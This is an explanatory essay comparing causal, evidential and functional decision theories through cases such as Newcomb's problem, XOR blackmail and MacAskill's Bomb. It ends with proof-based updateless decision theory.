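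Fusco doesn't say whether the past or the laws would have been different, and argues that the agent often doesn't need to know. In a version of the Hoboken problem where the agent is certain of D and the predictor uses D, the agent can still work out what to do. That is true of Hoboken, where the money depends only on the forecast and on where the agent goes, but it is harder to accept for a bet on D itself.

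### Counterfactuals or causation?

One response is McNamara's version of CDT, in which a hypothetical holds fixed the answer to whatever question is salient in the context. When Frank is debating whether L is a law, the answer to that question is held fixed, so a glass of water wouldn't have made him wrong about it. McNamara argues that his theory handles both of Ahmed's bets correctly and that the bet on the past differs from Newcomb's problem, where he still takes both boxes. Elga had considered an approach of this kind and thought it would be hard to say in general which facts to hold fixed for which decision, especially when one decision combines a bet on the laws with a bet on the past.

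In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), Brian Hedden argues that an agent should judge an action by what would probably happen if she did it, rather than by what it would cause. The two can differ. Suppose she wants a window broken and someone else has already thrown a rock at it. If she throws one too, hers will knock the other aside and break the window. Her throw would cause the breakage, but the window will break anyway, so throwing is wasted effort.

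Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, agrees with Hedden about the window but denies that Hedden's theory is distinct from CDT. He argues that the founders of CDT were concerned with influence, meaning whether the window's breaking depends on what the agent does. Nearly all of them stated their theories in terms of what would happen if the agent acted, and he shows that these theories largely agree with Hedden's.

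If Gallow is right, Hedden's theory isn't a separate way to avoid the problem of determinism. On Lewis's account, the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, although hardly anyone thinks that she influences the laws. Gallow denies, on the causal reading, both that the laws would have been violated and that the past would have been different. He says that if he were persuaded otherwise about either, he would conclude that her choice does influence it. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, doubts that Gallow can keep both the laws and the initial conditions unchanged. By Elga's result, a theory in which the laws and the initial conditions both keep their probabilities can't be suppositional.

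### Is a predictor a special case of the laws?

Fusco uses the same formulas for the laws and for Dolly, a former roommate who is very good at forecasting the agent's actions. If a predictor calculated her forecast from the state of the world in 1900 and the true laws, the forecast would only record whether H is true.

Even so, Dolly's forecast can turn out to be wrong. A small miracle in the agent's brain would change what the agent does without changing the forecast, which would then be false. H and D together entail what the agent does, so they can't both be true if the agent does something else. In this respect they are more like an exact twin's algorithm than an ordinary predictor.

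An agent's connection to the past is also much less selective than her connection to a twin. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature fix a muscle twitch or a rockfall just as firmly as a decision. But a prediction made by reading an agent's program depends specifically on her reasoning. Determinism alone therefore can't explain why a twin's action should vary with the agent's choice while the weather doesn't.

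A hypothetical could also keep both the laws and the exact state of the world in 1900. Whether the hand is raised then follows by calculation, so one would have to suppose that the calculation comes out differently, much as functional decision theorists suppose that an algorithm has a different output. Elga mentions hypotheticals about impossible worlds as a way to reject Suppositional, but warns that they give up fairly basic assumptions and need new foundations.

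Which fact a hypothetical can safely give up seems to depend on the payoffs. Nixon's clothes get clean whether or not a neuron misfired, so the miracle does no harm in that case. In the twin dilemma, a miracle in the agent's brain breaks the match between her action and her twin's, and her payoff depends on that match. A causal decision theorist therefore can't defend this hypothetical just by saying that everyone's hypotheticals give up some fact.

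## Is it enough to treat one's action as evidence?

An evidential decision theorist facing an exact twin is certain that their actions match, so she gives probability zero to outcomes in which they differ and never has to imagine them. She cooperates because conditioning on her cooperation leaves only mutual cooperation, worth 2, while conditioning on her defection leaves only mutual defection, worth 1. She doesn't need to intervene on anything, draw a graph or include a node for an algorithm. If the twin is imperfect, she weights the outcomes by the rate at which their actions match.

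The essay *Can you control the past* defends EDT by arguing that EDT evaluates an action by the payoff the agent should expect. A causal decision theorist, by contrast, can evaluate cooperation using a payoff that never occurs between exact twins.

EDT also uses simpler concepts. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, lists as one of EDT's advantages that probabilistic independence is much better understood than causal independence. An evidential decision theorist can ignore MacAskill's question of when two physical processes run the same algorithm, because she only has to judge how probable the other machine's output is given her own. If relying on such judgments always led to good decisions, logical dependence might explain why some probabilities have the values they do, but nobody would need the concept to decide what to do.

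### The smoking lesion

Treating one's action only as evidence is a problem because two quite different cases can have the same probabilities. In Skyrms's smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 per cent of them a fatal cancer. Only 1 per cent of other people get the cancer, and smoking doesn't cause it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, then smoking has an evidential value of $11,000 and refraining has one of $990,000. These are also the values of taking two boxes and one box in Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent accurate predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares get the evidential model of one problem from the other just by renaming the variables.

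An evidential decision theorist who takes one box also gives up smoking, although giving it up protects nobody. Yudkowsky and Soares show how the two cases differ by offering a causal decision theorist a binding commitment in each. She would commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast, because that would cause it to forecast one-boxing. She would turn down a commitment not to smoke, however early it came, because it wouldn't make her any healthier.

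The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that EDT doesn't forbid smoking if the agent knows herself well enough. The lesion works by making her want to smoke. Once she notices that desire (the "tickle" in what is called the tickle defence), smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion. Ahmed points out that this assumes she can observe everything that goes into her decision. If the lesion changes her preferences and she can't tell what they are, she may still have a reason not to smoke under EDT. But that is a strange situation, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the problem is unfair to EDT. In a population of evidential decision theorists nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. The problem therefore requires the agent to live among people who decide differently from her, without knowing that they do. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend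 that philosophers drop the example.

Eells's defence suggests a way for EDT to separate links from other correlations. A correlation due to a common cause disappears once the agent knows enough about the cause. But someone who has inspected two multiplying machines, and knows that both work, still expects their digits to match as long as she hasn't worked out the product. Perhaps, then, self-knowledge removes the misleading correlations and leaves the logical links alone. (Eells himself drew a different conclusion. According to Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, he thought that an agent who felt the pull of her own beliefs and desires would have no reason left to take one box.)

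### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is honest and never wrong finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what the agent would do on receiving a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000 and explains that the predictor has sent it if and only if exactly one of these is true:

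- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the agent won't pay on receiving the letter.

"XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both. The agent's policy and the state of the house together determine whether the letter arrives:

| Policy | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay if the letter comes** | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
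| **Refuse if the letter comes** | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Let p be the probability of termites before any letter comes. An agent disposed to pay expects to lose 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) dollars, and one disposed to refuse expects to lose 1,000,000p. Being disposed to pay therefore costs an extra $1,000 × (1 − p) on average and prevents no damage. If p is 1 per cent, the payer expects to lose $10,990 and the refuser $10,000.

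An evidential decision theorist who has received the letter pays anyway. If she pays, the house has no termites and she loses $1,000, whereas if she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1 million. By the same reasoning, she would pay almost any sum below a million. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, an artificial agent that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer asks for $100 million. On average, an agent that pays loses $100.2 million, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

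The termites and the agent's policy are independent, but they become correlated once she learns that the letter came, because the letter depends on both. Paying and having termites then exclude each other as strictly as one exact twin's cooperation excludes the other's defection. A rule about which combinations are possible is therefore not enough to distinguish a link from a misleading correlation. As with total cholesterol, when one variable changes, another must change too. By conditioning on the letter, the evidential decision theorist holds it fixed and lets the termites vary with her payment. But the predictor based the letter on a forecast of her behaviour, and that forecast had no effect on the termites.

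Eells's defence doesn't apply here because no hidden desire produces the correlation. Even if the agent knows all her beliefs and preferences, the letter still implies that the house is free of termites if she pays. Richard Jeffrey's ratification test doesn't help either. It accepts a choice only if that choice still looks best once the agent expects to make it, and paying still looks best to someone who expects to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the only way to stop her from paying is to make her certain beforehand that she won't, which would mean making the decision for her.

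A causal decision theorist refuses to pay, but her reasoning has its own flaw. If she has termites and asks what would have happened had she paid, she imagines getting the same letter and still having termites, which would make the letter false even though the predictor never makes mistakes. She keeps her money because this error happens not to affect the value of paying.

Isaacs and Levinstein designed a case without an unusual predictor. John's captors secretly toss a fair coin, and they will release him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. He sees a light in each of two rounds. Each light is red with probability 90 per cent if the coin landed tails and 10 per cent if it landed heads, and otherwise it is green. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. His captors then erase his memory, so he doesn't know which round he is in, but he is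 certain that he makes the same decision whenever he sees red.

Suppose John sees red. If he is someone who refuses to pay, the probability of torture is 90 per cent. If he is someone who pays, he may be looking at a light that he rigged himself, so red is weaker evidence that he will be tortured. Isaacs and Levinstein give exact figures for a version in which one light is bright and the other dim, so that he never has the same experience twice. There the probability falls to about 86.7 per cent. An evidential decision theorist pays to get this lower probability, but people who pay get tortured exactly as often as people who don't. John's two decisions are linked, since he is in effect his own twin, but neither is linked to the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratification test would probably change EDT's answer here, though they are sceptical of such tests.

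Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they object to his using Newcomb's problem to support the charge, because functional decision theorists also take one box, for a different reason.

### Actions the agent is sure not to take

EDT also can't evaluate an action that the agent is certain she won't take, because conditioning on that action would mean dividing zero by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares's formal statement of EDT leaves such actions out. An agent who is certain that she will take a $1 bill when she could take a $100 bill then has only one option to consider, so she takes the $1 and her certainty is correct. Wolfgang Spohn noted in 1977 that extreme beliefs of this sort can make an evidential decision theorist do anything.

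An evidential decision theorist will naturally reply that nobody should be that certain. Even someone set on the $1 might take the $100 if a cosmic ray hit her brain. Yudkowsky and Soares based a case on this reply. With a tiny probability, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she is sure that only a ray could make her take the $100, she expects taking it to lose her $900 overall. So she takes the $1 unless a ray hits her, which makes her belief correct.

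How sure does she have to be? Let e be the probability of a ray and d the probability that she would take the $100 of her own accord, both tiny. If she takes the $100, the probability that a ray made her do it is about e / (e + d), so taking it is worth about:

100 − 1,000 × e / (e + d)

This is more than $1 as long as d is greater than about 9.1e. If the chance of a ray is one in a billion, she goes wrong only if she puts her chance of freely choosing the larger bill below about nine in a billion. An evidential decision theorist can fairly call that an odd thing to believe about oneself, but can't explain why by appealing to EDT alone, since the belief is accurate and the agent acts on it correctly by EDT's standard.

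One could instead give every action some probability by having the agent occasionally act at random. Soares and Fallenstein mention inducing this kind of uncertainty but find it unsatisfactory. The twin dilemma shows one reason to agree with them. Suppose the twins' algorithm outputs "defect", but each twin has a separate randomiser that reverses the action with probability e. If one twin cooperates, her randomiser must have reversed her action, which is no evidence about whether the other twin's randomiser did the same. The other twin still cooperates with probability e. Cooperating is therefore worth 2e and defecting is worth 1 + 2e, so she defects, just as a causal decision theorist would.

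Suppose instead that she doesn't know what the algorithm outputs and thinks the two answers equally likely. If e is 1 per cent, the probability that her twin cooperates, given that she does, is about 98 per cent, so she cooperates. Every action has a nonzero probability in both cases, but she is uncertain about the shared algorithm's output only in the second. EDT takes the link between the twins into account only if the agent's probabilities already represent it, which requires her to be uncertain about the result of a calculation.

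### What evidential decision theorists reply

Ahmed's defence of EDT starts by noting that statistics about other people often don't apply to the agent. Suppose she wakes up without a clock and wonders whether to run to work. People who run tend to be late already, but many of them run because they know they are late. She doesn't know the time, so her running isn't evidence that she is late. *Can you control the past* adds that it is surprisingly hard to manage the news about things one can't affect. Someone who thinks her candidate probably lost yesterday's election doesn't become more hopeful by writing "wins decisively" across the newspaper. Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed would reserve Lewis's charge for theories that, unlike EDT, recommend manipulating one's own beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine.

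These replies work well against the smoking lesion and against careless uses of statistics, but they don't remove the correlation in XOR blackmail. There the agent's beliefs are accurate, and they need not be extreme, because she pays whether she starts out 1 per cent or 99 per cent confident that she will.

A more promising reply is that she should choose her policy before the letter arrives. The probability of termites is then p whichever policy she adopts, so conditioning on each policy favours refusing by $1,000 × (1 − p). John would also decide not to pay if he chose before seeing any light, since the coin is equally likely to land either way whatever his policy is. *Can you control the past* suggests that attractive versions of EDT need something like this, with the agent following the policy she would have wanted to commit to from a position in which she "forgets" some of what she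 now knows. It adds that it is very unclear which position that should be.

An evidential agent that tries to ignore its observations while still choosing one action at a time also faces a technical obstacle (Garrabrant 2017, *Conditioning on Conditionals*). It wants to condition on paying given the letter without updating on the letter itself, so it needs a way to represent what it would do with a letter in worlds where none arrives. Choosing whole policies provides one, but a policy covers situations that never occur, so it is a fact about how the agent decides and not just about what it does. Choosing earlier also doesn't help with a correlation that was there from the start. If people who refuse blackmail also tended to live in damp houses, refusing would be bad news about termites even before the letter came, unless Eells's defence removed the correlation.

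Treutlein (2017) reaches a similar position in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* without requiring the agent to forget anything. If the predictor forecasts her choice by simulating her, she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation, so she reasons more like someone choosing beforehand. How much this helps depends on how much weight she gives each possibility. If there is one simulation, which always sees the letter, and she gives equal weight to each instance of seeing the letter, then with p at 1 per cent the probability of termites is about 0.5 per cent if she pays and 2 per cent if she refuses. That difference is still worth far more to her than $1,000.

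Other writers accept that EDT isn't right in every case. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that Newcomb cases support CDT and that Ahmed's examples support EDT. He thinks an agent should reason evidentially when she assumes that facts beyond her influence determine her action. Christiano argued for EDT in an earlier post, but in *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018) he says he had left out an important argument for CDT, which concerns conditioning on the impossible.

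### What counts as dependence

The disagreement is partly about what it means for one thing to depend on another. For an evidential decision theorist, the termites depend on the payment if learning that she pays would change their probability, given everything else she knows. This relation is symmetric and changes with her information, so termites and payment are independent before the letter comes and perfectly dependent afterwards. For a causal or functional decision theorist, the termites depend on her choice only if they would be different had she chosen differently, and a letter cannot make that true.

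Because EDT treats an action only as evidence, an agent never has to suppose anything she knows to be impossible. When she considers cooperating with her twin, she looks only at possibilities she hasn't ruled out, and in those the algorithm outputs "cooperate" under ordinary mathematics. She doesn't need to say how arithmetic would differ if the algorithm's output were different. But this works only while she doesn't know what the algorithm outputs. Soares and Fallenstein observe that in a deterministic world, a sufficiently accurate description gives probability zero to every action the agent won't take. An agent that could work out its own choice in advance would therefore be unable to judge the alternatives by conditioning on them.

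## How does functional decision theory keep the link?

Functional decision theory (FDT) judges an option as CDT does, by intervening on a variable and seeing what changes, but it intervenes on a different variable. Levinstein and Soares sum up the difference with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." In the twin dilemma, a causal decision theorist sets only the movement of her own body, while a functional decision theorist sets the output of the algorithm that both twins run.

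### Drawing the graph

In Newcomb's problem, the forecast usually matches the choice because the predictor knows how the agent makes decisions. A causal graph can represent this with a node for the agent's predisposition, which has one arrow to her action and another to the forecast. A causal decision theorist intervenes on the action, which deletes the arrow from the predisposition to the action and leaves the forecast's probabilities unchanged.

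Yudkowsky and Soares replace the predisposition with a node for the output of the agent's decision algorithm in this situation. They draw arrows from this node to everything that computes or forecasts the output, here her action and the prediction. The agent then intervenes on the new node and recomputes everything downstream.

```
       Algorithm's output
          /          \
         v            v
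      Action      Prediction <--- Accuracy
         |            |
         |            v
         |          Box B
          \          /
           v        v
            Payoff
```

Accuracy is a random variable that makes the prediction right 99 per cent of the time. If the agent sets the algorithm's output to "one box", her body takes one box and the predictor has probably forecast that she would. No arrow runs from her action to box B, so she needn't believe she can send a signal into the past.

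The smoking lesion problem can have the same probabilities as Newcomb's problem, but a functional decision theorist draws a different graph for it. The cancer doesn't compute or predict the output of her algorithm, so the graph has no arrow from that output to the cancer. Her chance of cancer is therefore the same whichever action she considers, and she smokes, although she takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

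Physical events can't have arrows into the algorithm's node, because the output of a deterministic function on a given input is a mathematical fact. Levinstein and Soares illustrate the consequences with Joyce's Murder Lesion case. An agent has a gun aimed at a despot. Killing the despot is worth 10, but shooting and missing is worth −30, because the despot would take revenge. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them more likely to shoot but also makes them miss, and everyone else hits. The lesion can't change what a function outputs, so it must affect the agent's action in some other way.

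In the version Levinstein and Soares work out, everyone has a reflex either to shoot or to refrain, and the lesion makes the reflex to shoot more likely. The reflex takes over with probability y, so the agent's reasoning matters only with probability 1 − y. Shooting therefore adds (1 − y)(0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10), or 2(1 − y), to her expected utility. Refraining adds nothing, so she shoots. Levinstein and Soares concede that people who shoot may still do worse on average than people who don't, but they attribute this to factors that no decision theory could control.

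### The equation

In symbols, FDT is this rule:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[U | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a)]

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her graph, which has both logical and causal arrows, and x for what she has observed. The operation argmaxₐ returns the available action that gives the expression after it the highest value. That expression is her expected utility after an intervention, as in CDT.

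FDT(P, G, x) appears twice with different meanings. On the left, it is the action that the calculation produces. In quotation marks, which replace Yudkowsky and Soares's underlining, it is the name of a node in the agent's model. The agent sets this node to each action in turn, compares the results and takes the best action, which becomes the real output.

The node's name describes the model that contains the node. This isn't circular, because the agent can use the node without knowing its value. She only needs a name for the value, just as someone can refer to the millionth digit of pi without knowing what it is. Her model must also contain an accurate description of itself. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to construct such self-descriptions, and programs that print their own source code use the same technique.

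FDT also differs from CDT in how an agent uses observations. In CDT's formula, E[U | do(A = a), x], the observation x comes after the bar, so the agent updates her probabilities on it. In FDT's formula, x is part of the node's name. When she sees something new, she keeps her original probabilities and intervenes on a different node, the one for her algorithm's output given that observation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which she sets a whole policy at once, but they think the choice between the versions matters only in problems with several agents.

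### Solving Newcomb's problem

With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, the two hypotheticals are as follows:

| Algorithm's output | If the forecast is right | If the forecast is wrong | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One box** | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| **Two boxes** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

A functional decision theorist therefore takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares once print $999,000 for the first figure by mistake.) If the predictor is right with probability q, one box is better when

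1,000,000q > 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q)

The right-hand side equals 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q, so the condition holds when q > 0.5005. The predictor only needs to be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, the same threshold that Lewis found using conditional probabilities.

A functional decision theorist judges taking both boxes by imagining that her algorithm outputs "two boxes", in which case the predictor has probably left box B empty. She can do this even if she is certain that she will take one box, which an evidential decision theorist cannot. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to answer a common objection, that an agent who expects to take one box should be 99 per cent sure that the million is there, and could then take the extra $1,000 as well. They reply that her confidence is about what her algorithm in fact outputs, so it does not apply to the hypothetical in which she takes both boxes.

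Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a causal decision theorist imagines her body departing from her decision function. Schwarz disputes this in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). When he asks what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function outputs "one box". On that reading, the causal hypothetical contains a mistaken forecast and need not contain a malfunction in the agent. A fallible predictor could make that mistake, though an exact twin couldn't.

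The solution also depends on how the predictor works. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed functional decision theorist who knows this takes both boxes, because her eyes would be blue whatever she decided. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that FDT would therefore recommend taking both boxes in most versions of the problem it is supposed to solve, since he thinks most predictors are like this one. He also finds it implausible that the right choice could change when a simple physical process becomes just sophisticated enough to count as a predictor.

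Uncertainty about the graph weakens both objections. In the general form of their equation, Levinstein and Soares let the agent average over several possible graphs, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose she gives probability r to a predictor who models her reasoning with 99 per cent accuracy, and the remaining probability to a forecast that doesn't depend on her algorithm. Choosing one box raises the probability that box B is full by 0.98r, which adds $980,000r to her expected payoff but costs her $1,000. She should therefore take one box if r exceeds about 0.00102, so her choice will rarely depend on exactly when a process becomes a predictor. The objections are not weakened if she knows exactly how the predictor works but still can't say whether the forecast depends on her algorithm.

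### Mechanised graphs

FDT differs from CDT both in following logical links and in how it treats observations. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate these features by adding mechanism variables to the graph. The object-level variables are the familiar ones, such as the agent's decision, her utility and the prediction. Each of these has a mechanism variable, which determines how it responds to its object-level parents. The mechanism variable for a decision is the rule the agent follows to make it. If she has only one decision to make, that rule is her policy.

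In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor bases the forecast on what kind of agent she is. The theories then use different operations on the same graph:

| Theory | What the agent maximises | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | E[U \| decision, observations] | Her decision is evidence about her policy, and so about the forecast |
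| **CDT** | E[U \| do(decision), observations] | The intervention cuts her decision off from her policy, so the forecast stays as it was |
| **FDT** | E[U \| do(policy)] | Her decision and the forecast both change with her policy |

In the twin dilemma, the effect of do(policy) depends on what it means to set a policy. MacDermott and colleagues imagine that both twins have the same source code, which a compiler turns into a working policy for each of them. On the physical reading, intervening on the agent's policy changes only the result of compiling her copy of the code. Her twin's policy stays the same, because the source code is a common cause of the two policies and neither policy affects the other. On the logical reading, the intervention changes how the code compiles everywhere, so her twin's policy changes too. An agent who chooses a policy therefore still defects on the physical reading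 and cooperates only on the logical one.

MacDermott and colleagues combine three ways of calculating expected utility with two ways of treating observations. An updateful agent chooses a decision and conditions on what she has seen, while an updateless agent chooses a policy without conditioning on what she has seen. They define FDT as the updateless theory that uses logical links.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
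|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| **CDT** | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| **Updateful FDT** | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| **Updateless EDT** | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| **Updateless CDT** | One box | One box | Defect |
| **FDT** | One box | One box | Cooperate |

### When the agent can see the money

Transparent Newcomb isolates the effect of updatelessness. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do if she saw both boxes full. Once she sees the million, she knows that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000, so followers of EDT and CDT take both.

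A functional decision theorist instead compares two outputs for the input "box B is full", using the probabilities she had before she looked. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw box B empty.

- If the output is "one box", the forecast is right 99 per cent of the time and she gets $1,000,000. Otherwise she sees an empty box and gets $1,000 with probability q. The total is 990,000 + 10q dollars.
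- If the output is "two boxes", the predictor leaves box B empty 99 per cent of the time, and she gets $1,000 with probability q. Otherwise she sees the million and gets $1,001,000. The total is 10,010 + 990q dollars.

Taking both boxes is better when box B is empty, so q is 1 and the totals are $990,010 and $11,000. She leaves the $1,000 behind even though she can see the million. When she imagines taking both boxes, she mostly imagines finding box B empty. Schwarz points out that this hypothetical therefore can't be about what would happen if she took both full boxes. He recommends that functional decision theorists describe it only as a supposition about what their theory outputs.

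Updateless CDT also recommends one box, without using logical links, because the predictor's forecast depends physically on the agent's policy. An agent who follows logical links but conditions on seeing the million takes both boxes, because every option she compares then includes a full box B. In the twin dilemma, by contrast, the agent observes nothing that could distinguish one policy from another, so being updateless doesn't help her cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues stress that, to act as she would have committed herself to act, an agent must both choose a policy and stop conditioning on what she sees.

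A causal decision theorist can accept all this and still take both boxes. An agent standing in front of the boxes can't physically change the policy that the predictor studied in the past. Updateless CDT therefore identifies what sort of agent it would have been best to be, but she wants to know what to do now. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she would have committed herself to taking one box if warned in time, and that an agent who can predictably act as if she had done so doesn't need the warning. They add that an evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold in this problem, because seeing the money harms her. They find it alarming that a rational agent should expect to be worse off for learning something.

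Transparent problems also need careful wording. Suppose an accurate predictor fills box B if and only if she forecasts that the agent will take one box, and the forecast doesn't specify what the agent will see. An agent who takes one box if box B is empty and both if it is full would falsify every forecast, so no predictor could be accurate about her. The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoids this by forbidding such policies. MacDermott and colleagues instead make the forecast depend on the agent's policy, for example on what she would do if she saw a full box. This removes the loop in which the forecast affects her decision and her decision affects the forecast.

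### Earlier theories

Philosophers had defended choosing policies or dispositions well before FDT, including David Gauthier in 1994, in work on threats and assurances, and Meacham in 2010. Schwarz also says FDT closely resembles the theory in Gauthier's earlier book *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", and complains that the version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper he refereed cited neither.

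The more direct predecessors of FDT came from online discussions of how to design artificial agents. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. An agent who follows it uses her initial probabilities, which she never updates, to choose how to respond to each possible observation. In 2010 Yudkowsky published timeless decision theory, in which the agent intervenes on a node that represents the computation she is carrying out. FDT combines that node with Dai's treatment of observations. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski, who works on these theories, describes FDT as a deliberately vague umbrella term and updateless decision theory as a more concrete example of the main points.

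The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn arrived at one-boxing independently. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), he argued that causal decision theorists should take one box if their models also represent how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her actions. His theory is still causal and doesn't need logical arrows. Levinstein and Soares call it a very non-standard version of CDT, and MacDermott and colleagues see some similarity between it and the updateful version of FDT.

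### The bomb

The best-known objection to FDT is MacAskill's Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation chose the right one. The predictor makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion forecasts, and left a note saying that the simulation chose the right box and the bomb is therefore in the left. The agent is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will predict her choices again.

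CDT and EDT both recommend taking the right box and paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends the left box. If the agent's algorithm output "left", the simulation would have output it too, so there would almost certainly have been no bomb and she would have saved $100. Before the forecast, a policy of taking the left box gives her a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking the right box will almost certainly cost her $100. "Left" is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is as bad for her as losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

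MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. When an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each action would bring her, she should choose the action with the highest payoff. An agent who sees the bomb and takes the left box violates this principle.

Schwarz's cases are less gruesome but make a similar point. In one, a blackmailer who predicts people extremely well threatens to ruin the agent by exposing a secret unless she pays $1. Nothing like this will ever happen to her again. A functional decision theorist refuses, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz answers that this is irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed, since she can no longer avoid the threat.

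In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He would rather exist in misery than not exist, and his father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father might not have had him, so FDT recommends having them. The man's disposition has no effect on his father, so this recommendation comes from the logical link between their choices. Schwarz takes the case to show that functional decision theorists can have worse lives than causal ones, even when one judges them by their dispositions.

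Defenders of FDT judge the agent by her prospects before the forecast. By that standard, someone who burns is like a gambler who lost a good bet that had a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing. Demski argues that any statement of a decision problem should include how agents come to be in it. The description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, which implies far more likely outcomes in which there is no bomb, and he counts those too.

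MacAskill objects that judging choices by earlier probabilities is absurd in ordinary life. Someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches, but has since learned that she prefers hummus, should order hummus. Demski agrees that she should, but says that the earlier probabilities already favour the policy of ordering whichever she turns out to prefer. Here, choosing a policy in advance gives the same result as updating. The results differ in Bomb because what the agent sees depends on a prediction of how she would respond to it.

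A commenter on MacAskill's post noticed that FDT's answer also depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, the agent's response to an actual bomb had no effect on the forecast. Her policy can then be to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one holds a bomb, and FDT recommends paying the $100. If the simulation saw a bomb, she can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. The commenter adds that someone who cares only about herself might still pay, since only the real person can burn, and that updateless decision theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness.

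Bomb doesn't count against logical links as such, because an agent who follows them but conditions on seeing the bomb pays the $100, as an updateful functional decision theorist would. But she also takes both boxes when she sees the million, and refuses to pay Parfit's driver once she is safely in the city. Someone who thinks it rational to pay the driver has already rejected Guaranteed Payoffs, because the agent in the city knows exactly what each option will bring her. Rejecting it leads to a much worse outcome in Bomb, but the reasoning is the same.

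MacAskill proposes applying CDT to dispositions as well as acts, so that it can be rational to become someone who pays drivers or refuses blackmailers even if the acts that follow are irrational. Schwarz suggests designing agents who follow CDT but have different desires, such as concern for others that makes them cooperate or pride that makes them refuse blackmail. Both proposals provide many of the benefits that Yudkowsky and Soares claim for FDT, but neither implies that the agent should take the left box once she has seen the bomb.

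### Finding the graph

FDT needs a finished graph before it can recommend anything. Pearl showed how to infer much of a causal graph from observation and experiment. MacDermott and colleagues explain that one could in principle build a model for CDT by randomly assigning actions to agents in the same situation, as long as no predictor could foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, one would assign policies instead. But no experimenter can assign a new output to a mathematical function. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's epistemic problem, because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn what she needs to know.

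They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. It uses only ordinary conditional probabilities, and they think it disagrees with FDT only in cases that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. MacAskill is more critical, writing that FDT is "a promissory note" more than a new decision theory unless it comes with an account of which things depend on an agent's algorithm.

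Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to infer the graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem in functional decision theory. They also don't know whether Pearl-style graphs can represent logical dependencies satisfactorily.

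## Can proofs show how one program's choice bears on another's?

Proof-based decision theory replaces functional decision theory's graph with a search for mathematical proofs. It represents the world as a computer program, E(), which contains the agent's program, A(), and returns a payoff. An agent with the code of both programs can try to prove what payoff follows from each of its options.

The proofs usually start from Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Because logicians can encode programs as numbers, PA can express claims such as "A() outputs 'cooperate'". Soares and Fallenstein use it to make Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) precise:

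```
UDT(E, A):
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each policy p:
            if PA proves "if A() = p, then E() = o":
                return p
    return the first policy on the list
```

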